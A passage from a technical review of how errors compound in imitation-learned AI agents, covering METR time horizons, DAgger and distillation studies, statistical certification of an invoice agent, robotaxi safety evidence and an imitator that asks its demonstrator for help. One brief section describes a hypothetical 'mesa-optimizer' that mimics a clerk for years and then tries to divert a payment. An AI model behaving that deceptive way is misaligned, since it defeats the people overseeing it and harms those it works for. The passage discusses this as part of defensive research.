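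The usual reply to LeCun is that models notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose a run that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, and a run that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.1 at each later step. The chance of being off track then stays below 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent, however long the run. Without repair, it would be 63 percent after 1,000 steps. The exponential decline returns if some mistakes are final. For example, an invoice agent can correct an amount in a draft but cannot take back a payment. If one mistake in ten is final, 90 percent of runs avoid a final mistake for 1,000 steps, and 37 percent do so for 10,000. LeCun's formula therefore holds if e counts only the mistakes that the agent never repairs. How common those are is an open question.

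Models have become better at recovering from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a later model. The later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

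### Success rates on longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is unrelated to the horizon T in the theorems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as a function of that time. A model's 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate.

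In early 2025 the longest 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks to its suite for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

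This roughly fortyfold rise in 20 months shows that the way language models generate text does not impose a fixed limit on task length. It is much weaker evidence about compounding, because an agent that rarely errs and one that errs often but repairs its mistakes can have the same horizon. Longer tasks also differ from short ones in ways other than length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

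The exact horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Success also depends on the kind of work. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

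### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether METR's data fit the simplest possible account, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one makes the whole task fail, and that agents at the time were not good at recovering from mistakes.

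The fit was rough. A constant failure rate puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but METR had found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. People also did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at that length.

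In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. The table shows the success rates these values imply.

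| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling failure rate makes an agent more reliable on very long tasks than a constant rate would, but less reliable on short ones. With a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, an agent would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes under a constant rate, but only up to about two minutes if k is 0.6. Both figures are uncertain. Ord notes that METR's curve and the new one fit the data almost equally well, yet their estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of 20.

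An agent's failure rate can decline across tasks of increasing length even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works through a single task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 1 per hour. Across the whole suite, the rate appears to fall from 0.55 per hour for the shortest tasks to 0.11 for five-hour tasks, because nearly all the agent's successes at that length are on the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, which is what compounding would produce.

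Zhao's remedy is to run the same task twice. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises within tasks, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at some length shorter than 2t. If the rate falls, that length is longer than 2t.

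Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's published runs. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the matching length was typically about 1.3 times the original, and all five 95 percent intervals excluded 2. In the newer release, the interval excluded 2 for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured the human time instead of estimating it.

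Even the older result has a second explanation. If a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time it takes a human, failure rises in the same pattern without any mistake leading to another. Runs that share a hidden fault, such as the same broken server, would also bias the estimate toward a rising rate, although Zhao reduced this risk by comparing runs started at different times. Separating the explanations would require running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, and METR's data do not include such runs.

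### On-policy distillation and DAgger for agents

Researchers can study compounding more directly in training experiments, where they can change which situations the learner trains on. The main technique is *on-policy distillation*, in which a stronger model, the teacher, takes the demonstrator's role. The learner attempts a task, and for each token it writes, the teacher computes its own probability of writing that token after the same history. Training then raises the learner's probability for tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the learner, and lowers it for the rest. The usual objective is to minimize the KL divergence from learner to teacher, averaged over the histories that the learner itself produces.

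Like DAgger, on-policy distillation measures error in the situations the learner itself reaches, which is the kind of error in the uTε bound. But it only scores what the learner did, whereas DAgger's labels can teach an action the learner has never tried. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies often withhold from users of their models.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. They trained two small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. As in the original algorithm, the teacher acted in a shrinking share of the turns and labeled all of them. The agents trained on 2,338 tasks and were tested on 466 from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests.

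| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on success or failure | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful runs by the teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Sampling error on each figure is about two percentage points, so the lead over cloning is modest for the smaller model and clearer for the larger one. The reinforcement learning runs used only 293 tasks, so that row is a weak comparison.

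Li and colleagues also looked for covariate shift directly. At several points in training, they had the 4B learner attempt 100 tasks and measured its divergence from the teacher on the histories it reached. The cloned learner's divergence fell from about 0.27 per token to 0.10, but further training on the teacher's runs raised it to 0.126, as the theory allows. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

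Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, found a similar effect in a much stronger learner, which solved 53.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified before training. One method had the learner respond at single turns taken from the teacher's runs, mostly early ones, and trained it on the teacher's scores for those responses. This raised success only to 53.9 percent. When the single turns came from the learner's own live runs, success reached 57.7 percent. Their own method, which includes runs that the learner starts and the teacher finishes, reached 59.5 percent, still short of the teacher's 67.2. The teacher was less certain about the learner's responses close to the point where the teacher had taken over, so its scores may be least reliable in the situations that cloning leaves out.

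### Early mistakes that an agent could have repaired

An agent may fail to recover from a mistake because recovery is impossible or because it has not learned how. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household jobs such as heating an egg. A program that sees the full state of the simulated house can calculate the shortest route to finishing the job from any point. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it lengthens that route or makes the job impossible.

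The researchers ran three models on 140 jobs each. Of the 262 failed runs, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first pivotal mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30, and the agent then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering. The researchers then replayed the 72 such failures of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, from the first pivotal mistake with different kinds of help.

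| Help during the replay | Replays that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Correct action at one later turn | 17% |
| Correct action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake left in, correct action at the next two turns | 58% |

Recoverability, in the sense used in the bounds, was good, since two turns of competent help were almost as valuable as never making the mistake. The replays fit the worst-case proof, in which one error spoils the remaining steps, only because the agent stayed in control. The helper knew where every object was, which no teacher in real work would, and its correct actions may have revealed some of that to the agent. But He and colleagues later trained a model to recover, and it did so without this help about nine times as often as the untrained model.

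Ordinary on-policy distillation did little for these failures. With a better-informed copy of Qwen3-8B as the teacher, it cut the share of jobs that the model failed from 79 to 56 percent, but the share failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 percent. Training nearly eliminated the original mistakes, whose median probability fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the correct actions still had a probability below 1 percent at each of these turns. When a learner almost never tries the right action, the teacher has no chance to reward it, and the learner switches to another wrong action.

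PivotOPD therefore adds demonstrations at selected points. A teacher model reads each finished run, picks out the turns where the learner probably went wrong, and gives a better action for each of those turns and the next few. The learner trains on responses that lead to those actions, starting from the situations its own mistakes created. This raised a software agent's success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation. In ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter learner completed 73.7 percent of tasks with the full method and 62.6 percent when the same kind of help came at random turns instead of selected ones.

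### When the teacher can still finish the task

If compounding errors explained most failures of on-policy distillation, the learner's mistakes would lead it to situations the teacher couldn't handle either, and the teacher's scores would be useless there. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) tested this by finding the turns where an untrained 4-billion-parameter learner disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher, keeping those from the fifth turn onward, and having the teacher take over eight times from each. The table compares the results in household jobs, online shopping and simulated science experiments with the teacher's success rate on whole tasks alone.

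| Environment | Learner continues | Teacher takes over | Teacher works alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

The teacher beat the learner in all three environments, and Zhao and Yu conclude that the compounding-error account is incomplete. Their results do not refute it, because the teacher's lead is small and, in two environments, the teacher did far worse from the learner's situations than from a fresh start. Part of that drop must have other causes, because the learner had already used some of the limited turns, and the selected tasks may have been harder than average. The last column also comes from a separate set of test tasks.

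Zhao and Yu blame how the teacher gives feedback. The learner often failed by looking around too much and running out of turns. Each extra look is reasonable on its own, and the teacher scores each token without knowing how the run will end, so it does not penalize the delay. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, the probability it gave to the learner's hesitating words fell by 8 to 13 percent, two to three times as much as for most of the learner's other words. They then trained the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the takeover, and used it to train a new learner.

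| Environment | 4B learner, ordinary teacher | 4B learner, retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| WebShop | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 34.6% | 47.8% |

With the ordinary teacher, this learner did slightly better than the teacher, so by the measure J(π) − J(π⋆) it had no shortfall for compounding errors to explain. But it had also learned to delay as the teacher did. In ALFWorld rooms from training, the teacher ran out of turns in 40 percent of runs and the learner in 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for a learner taught by the retrained teacher. The smaller 2-billion-parameter learner did fall short of the ordinary teacher in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so imitation error still mattered there.

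### Models in the place of human demonstrators

In all of these training studies, the demonstrator is another model or a copy of the learner, and the main score is whether the agent completed the task. The studies help explain how an agent's own mistakes lead to failure, but they provide little evidence about how closely an agent follows people. The largest gains in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* came from making the learner behave less like the original teacher, which an imitation-based standard would count against the learner.

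Of the results here, Li and colleagues' divergence measurement comes closest to testing imitation, and even the better learner was far from matching its teacher. Its divergence of 0.10 per token adds up to 100 over a run of 1,000 tokens. A divergence that large gives an assessor no useful limit on how much more likely any event is with the learner than with the teacher. Some of the divergence is harmless variation in wording, but we can't tell from the total how much.

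A human demonstrator could not replace the teacher in on-policy distillation, because people cannot state the probability that they would have written each word of someone else's work. An experienced programmer could still provide the labels DAgger needs, but Li and colleagues' teacher labeled every turn of every run, and having a person do that would be slow and expensive.

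## How much evidence would certify an agent over a long task?

Suppose the accounts office will let the invoice agent work alone if no bad event, such as a payment to the wrong account, becomes more than one percentage point more likely than with the clerk. Over a run of T steps, an error rate of ε per step in the situations the clerk encounters raises the chance of any event by at most Tε, so the office needs ε to be at most 0.01/T. That allows one disagreement in 10,000 steps if a run takes 100 steps, and one in a million if it takes 10,000.

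The assessor cannot observe ε directly, only test the agent a limited number of times and ask which error rates the results rule out. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, use a standard formula for tests without a failure. If the failure rate is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor rules out, at 95 percent confidence, every p that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

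(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials limit the failure rate to about 1 percent, and 3 million limit it to one in a million.

If every step were an independent trial, certifying the agent on a 10,000-step task would take 3 million steps without a disagreement. That equals 300 runs, and the number of runs is the same for any task length. The assessor can therefore count runs instead of steps, taking 300 recordings that the developer did not use in training and asking the agent for an action at every step. A recording counts as matched only if the agent chose the clerk's action throughout. If all 300 match, at most 1 percent of runs contain a disagreement. This share is the same whether the clerk or the agent does the work, and only runs with a disagreement can make an event more likely, so the office's guarantee holds for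 any T.

Certifying an agent over a longer task doesn't take more recordings, but each recording is harder to match. The table shows this for an agent with an error of 0.001 at every step.

| Steps per run (T) | Highest error that meets the 1% limit | Chance that the agent matches one recording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.7% |
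| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

Even at 100 steps, this agent would match all 300 recordings only about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that disagrees with the clerk in one run in 1,000, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent must disagree in no more than about one run in 2,850, which on a 10,000-step task means about one step in 28 million. An assessor who expects a few disagreements can plan a larger test, since one disagreement in about 475 recordings, or three in about 775, supports the same 1 percent limit.

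### What counts as one trial

Counting runs instead of steps also avoids underestimating the error when failures are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose the agent cannot read the invoices of one supplier, who sends 5 percent of them, and goes wrong at every step of those runs. If the assessor tests 30 runs of 1,000 steps, there is a 21 percent chance that none of them comes from that supplier, and the assessor then sees 30,000 steps without a disagreement. Treating the steps as independent trials gives an error rate of at most one in 10,000, when the real rate is 500 times that. Treating the runs as the trials gives an upper limit of about 10 percent of runs, which is consistent with the real 5 percent.

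Runs can also depend on each other. If the 300 test invoices come from only ten suppliers, and the agent gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the test contains only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26 percent.

Roboticists who evaluate cloned policies face the same problem. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculate lower bounds on a policy's success rate from a small number of runs. These bounds hold only if the runs are independent and conditions stay the same throughout. Conditions would change if the light in the laboratory changed as the sun set, or if software were updated halfway through a test in an office. Vincent and colleagues also advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

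Fixing the number of recordings in advance matters because deciding when to stop based on the results weakens the guarantee. Suppose the assessor plans 300 recordings, finds one disagreement, adds another 174, and passes the agent if those contain none. An agent that disagrees in exactly 1 percent of runs now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.5 percent, even though the result looks like a legitimate test of 474 recordings. Further extensions would raise it again.

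*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets the assessor decide after every trial whether to stop. It needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier similar tests, and it gives no verdict if the evidence stays weak. The test compares the success rates of two policies, so it could show that an agent completes more invoices than the clerk, but not that the two work alike. Snyder and colleagues note that robotics groups usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, partly because a person has to reset the scene each time. If every trial succeeds, the assessor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent after 60 trials, or below about 26 percent after 10.

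### Clerks who disagree with themselves

The test of 300 recordings assumes a predictable clerk. If the clerk queries a tenth of slightly wrong totals at random, even a perfect copy will disagree with the recorded action on 18 percent of such totals. If every recording contained one such total, the perfect copy would match all 300 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

Showing the clerk the same cases again, and using the clerk's own rate of disagreement as the threshold, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the clerk's second answers differ from the first 18 percent of the time, and an agent passes if it differs from the clerk no more often than that. An agent that approves everything would pass, because it differs from the clerk in only 10 percent of these cases. It would even score better than the perfect copy, although it never queries a supplier and so would miss any overcharging that only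 a query would catch.

Comparing frequencies quickly reveals the difference, since in 100 such cases the clerk would query about ten and the agent none. This method works for kinds of cases that the assessor has picked out in advance, but not for whole runs. Hardly any long run occurs twice, so the assessor cannot estimate how often the clerk would produce each one.

Labeling can add inconsistency, as it did for the students in Laskey and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, so some of the disagreement between a clerk and an agent could come from inconsistent labels.

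A panel could instead judge whether each departure from the clerk was acceptable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did something similar with crash reports about driverless cars. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, accepted an answer when two of the three agreed, and discussed the rest. They checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 percent of those they had judged not reportable. An office could check the judgments of a panel of clerks against later corrections to the books. The panel would be testing whether the agent's work was acceptable, so an agent quite unlike the clerk might also pass.

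### Recordings, labels and outcomes

The assessor can score the agent on recordings, have the clerk label the situations the agent reaches, or let the agent finish its runs and check the results. The table shows how much evidence each procedure requires at 95 percent confidence for a 1,000-step task, assuming a predictable clerk and a recoverability u of 2.

| Procedure | Evidence that no event is more than one point likelier | Evidence of at most one extra spoiled entry per run |
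|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the clerk's recordings | 300 recordings, matched at every step | 3,000 recordings, matched at every step |
| Labeling the agent's situations | 300 runs (300,000 labels), all in agreement | 6,000 labels from separate runs, all in agreement |
| Checking outcomes | 300 runs without the event, for one named event | 3,000 runs without a spoiled entry |

*Scoring on recordings* takes the least effort, because the clerk has already done the work and the agent never touches a live account. A pass also covers events that nobody thought to list. But the assessor has to assume that one disagreement with the clerk can spoil all 1,000 entries, so certifying the limit on spoiled entries takes ten times as many recordings.

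*Labeling the agent's situations* requires somewhere safe for the agent to run and a lot of the clerk's time. Because the extra cost is at most uTε, an office with u = 2 needs an error rate of at most one in 2,000, which 6,000 labels without a disagreement can establish. Labeling one randomly chosen step from each of 6,000 runs keeps the trials independent and, at ten seconds a label, takes the clerk about 17 hours. Repairing mistakes does not help with the limit on any bad event, and labeling 300 complete runs for that limit would take the clerk about 830 hours.

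The labels do not measure u, however. If the office assumes a wrong entry spoils two entries but it actually spoils 200, the same 6,000 labels support a limit of 100 extra spoiled entries per run instead of one.

*Checking outcomes* doesn't require judging individual steps, so it works even if the clerk's choices vary. It gives a limit on the agent's own failure rate, without comparing the agent to the clerk. The limit covers only events that the office has named and can detect, and a payment to a plausible but wrong account may go unnoticed for months.

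If the clerk sometimes fails too, the assessor may want to compare the two error rates. Suppose both get 2 percent of invoices wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the agent's error rate is at most one percentage point higher than the clerk's, the assessor needs about 2,400 runs from each. A rarer error requires more runs. If the clerk pays the wrong account once in 10,000 runs, the assessor needs 15,000 agent runs without a wrong payment to show that the agent makes this error at most twice as often. An agent exactly as good as the clerk would pass that test only 22 percent of the time.

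Averages can also hide a few very bad runs, so Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of results. With 300 runs, the share of runs that spoil more than ten entries is at most about seven percentage points above the observed share. The same margin holds simultaneously for 50 entries or any other number. Seven points is a wide margin for an office that wants to rule out rare disasters.

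### Invoices the test left out

All these limits apply only to the mix of tasks the assessor sampled for the test. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table, then tested it with other objects added. When none of them was red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, giving a lower bound of 64 percent on its success rate at 95 percent confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5 percent.

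It was hard to predict by intuition which changes would affect a policy's performance. In simulation, recoloring a can and the floor under it badly hurt one policy, while turning a cube blue made little difference to another. Vincent and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference and recommend testing the policy directly in each new setting.

In the accounts office, even a small share of work missing from the test sample can add more disagreement than the certified limit. Suppose a test shows that the agent disagrees with the clerk in at most 1 percent of runs, and the office then takes on a new kind of invoice that makes up 5 percent of its work. If the agent gets all of those wrong, it disagrees in up to 0.95 × 1 + 5 = 5.95 percent of runs. The test also doesn't cover a retrained agent, because retraining produces a different policy.

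### Driving as a precedent

Regulators and car companies judge driverless cars by outcomes, and they have already had to decide how much evidence shows that such a car is as safe as a human driver.

Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

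Ten years later, driverless cars have covered a comparable distance while carrying paying passengers. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It puts its rate of crashes involving serious injury or death at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a 95 percent reduction. Those miles are enough for a clear result because the difference is so large and serious injuries are much more common than deaths. For deaths alone, Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

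The independent study by Teoh and colleagues covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The overall rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, close to the 82 percent reduction that Waymo reports for a longer period. Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for new cities or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their institute's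 president describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

Waymo mostly pools the miles driven by successive versions of its software, because splitting them would leave less evidence about each version. Its crash rates are therefore averages over past releases. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, the company relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by simulations and other tests.

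The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the reference. Police records include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues point out, they show how people drive on average and not how well a person could drive. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a stricter reference, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It does not publish a crash rate for such drivers, mainly because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

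UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, also sets a stricter standard. Where the regulation gives no specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex contains two computer models of such a driver. An assessor can simulate another car cutting in and judge the system by whether the model driver would have avoided a crash. This takes far fewer miles than counting crashes, but the result depends on the model. In simulations of 38 near-crashes from real traffic, one of the two models generally braked later than the human drivers had.

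The newer UN regulation on automated driving also refers to a "competent and careful driver" but doesn't specify a model of one. A proposed amendment to its guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine what such a driver would achieve, and no method would count as better than the others.

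## Can an imitator be made to stop or ask for help in unfamiliar situations?

A certificate covers only the kinds of invoice in the test, and the accounts office will eventually receive others. An agent that noticed an unfamiliar invoice and passed it to the clerk would do less harm than one that guessed. Researchers have proved guarantees for agents that ask the demonstrator when they are unsure and for agents that stop partway through a run.

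### Agents that get only one run

Most guarantees for imitation learning assume that the task can be restarted. DAgger sends the learner back to the beginning in every round, and a test of 300 recordings treats each one as a separate attempt under the same conditions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out that a driving agent can start again if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Their other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. A relationship with a real client can't be restarted, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want. The assumption holds only partly in the accounts office, where each invoice begins a new run but the supplier records, the bank balance and the suppliers' goodwill carry over.

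An agent that has only one run can fail completely if it learns by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Some guarantees avoid this difficulty by judging the agent only on the situations it has reached, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because no action there could do better. If the agent can ask a mentor who knows the safe action, one answer solves the problem.

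Cohen and colleagues review several rules that engineers had already tried for deciding when to ask for help. In 2017, Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho trained a second predictor to estimate the imitator's error, and the imitator asked for help when the estimate passed a threshold. In 2019, Menda and colleagues trained several imitators and gave the demonstrator control when the imitators disagreed too much or when the chosen action was too far from the demonstrator's. In 2021, Hoque and colleagues observed that people find it more convenient to help for one long stretch than for many short ones. Their imitator started asking at Zhang and Cho's threshold and continued until the estimated error fell below a second, lower threshold. This required more help in total but interrupted the demonstrator less often. These rules worked well in experiments, but all the experiments let the imitator start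 over.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed learns during its only run. It begins with a list of candidate policies that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights. Each time the demonstrator has chosen an action, the imitator multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
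2. It picks out the plausible candidates. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives. It takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it lets the demonstrator choose.

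If h is everything that has happened so far, the probability of asking is

θ = 1 − Σ_a min π(a | h)

where the minimum is over the plausible candidates π. A small α keeps more candidates in the set, which makes the imitator more cautious and leads it to ask more often.

Suppose three candidates for the clerk's policy are still plausible. When a total is slightly off, they contact the supplier with probability 5, 10 and 15 percent respectively, and otherwise approve the invoice. The agent takes each action with its lowest probability under any candidate, so it approves 85 percent of the time, contacts the supplier 5 percent of the time, and asks the clerk the remaining 10 percent. As the clerk's answers accumulate, the wrong candidates become less plausible and the agent asks less.

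The minimum protects the office as long as the clerk's true policy is one of the plausible candidates. The agent then never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the clerk would. Asking adds at most θ times the clerk's own probability, so the total satisfies

probability of a with the imitator ≤ (1 + θ) × probability of a with the clerk

An action that the clerk would never take has probability zero. Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* applies this to "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue their own goals. Such a candidate could copy the clerk for years, keep a high weight, and then try to divert a payment. The true policy gives that payment a probability near zero, which lowers the minimum, so the agent asks the clerk instead.

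### Guarantees for a single run

Let w be the starting weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy remains plausible throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far smaller than w. Their other results depend on s.

*Limited querying.* The expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most s, so the imitator must ask less and less often, but it might never stop asking. For example, if θ were 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the sum of the cubes would be only about 2.6, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

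The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes, so the limit on θ³ also limits the expected sum of θ over t steps to s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). By the inequality above, each step adds at most θ to the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator. The divergence between whole runs therefore grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), apart from a small correction for the chance that the true policy drops out of the plausible set. Because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the average divergence per step goes to zero.

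*Preserved unlikeliness.* Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator does all the work. While the true policy remains plausible, and for extremely small p, the probability of the event with the imitator is at most roughly

t² s / (ln(1/p))³

This limit goes to zero as p does. Cohen and colleagues argue that it covers a concern that theorems with bounded costs leave out. They think we should worry much more when an event's probability rises from one in a billion to 1 percent than when it rises from 1 to 2 percent, because people usually have good reasons for keeping an event as rare as one in a billion.

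The last two results assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. This assumption fails in an office if colleagues check the agent's entries more carefully than the clerk's, or if suppliers reply differently once they know they are dealing with software.

### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, candidate policies. A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own.

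With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, no client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run on average. That is 1.5 percent of all steps, but a client needed a restaurant in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in about 4 percent of the steps that required a decision.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the true policy gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22. One plausible candidate gave it only 0.11, so the imitator chose it on its own with probability 0.11 and left the remaining probability to the demonstrator. The imitator was still cautious about this client, who had asked for a restaurant only about 60 times.

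The theorems guarantee almost nothing at this scale. There are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing. If all the candidates start with equal weight, w is 3⁻¹² and s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

| Quantity over 32,768 steps | Limit from the theorem | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of θ³ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 32,768 |
| KL divergence, imitator to demonstrator | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 32,768 |
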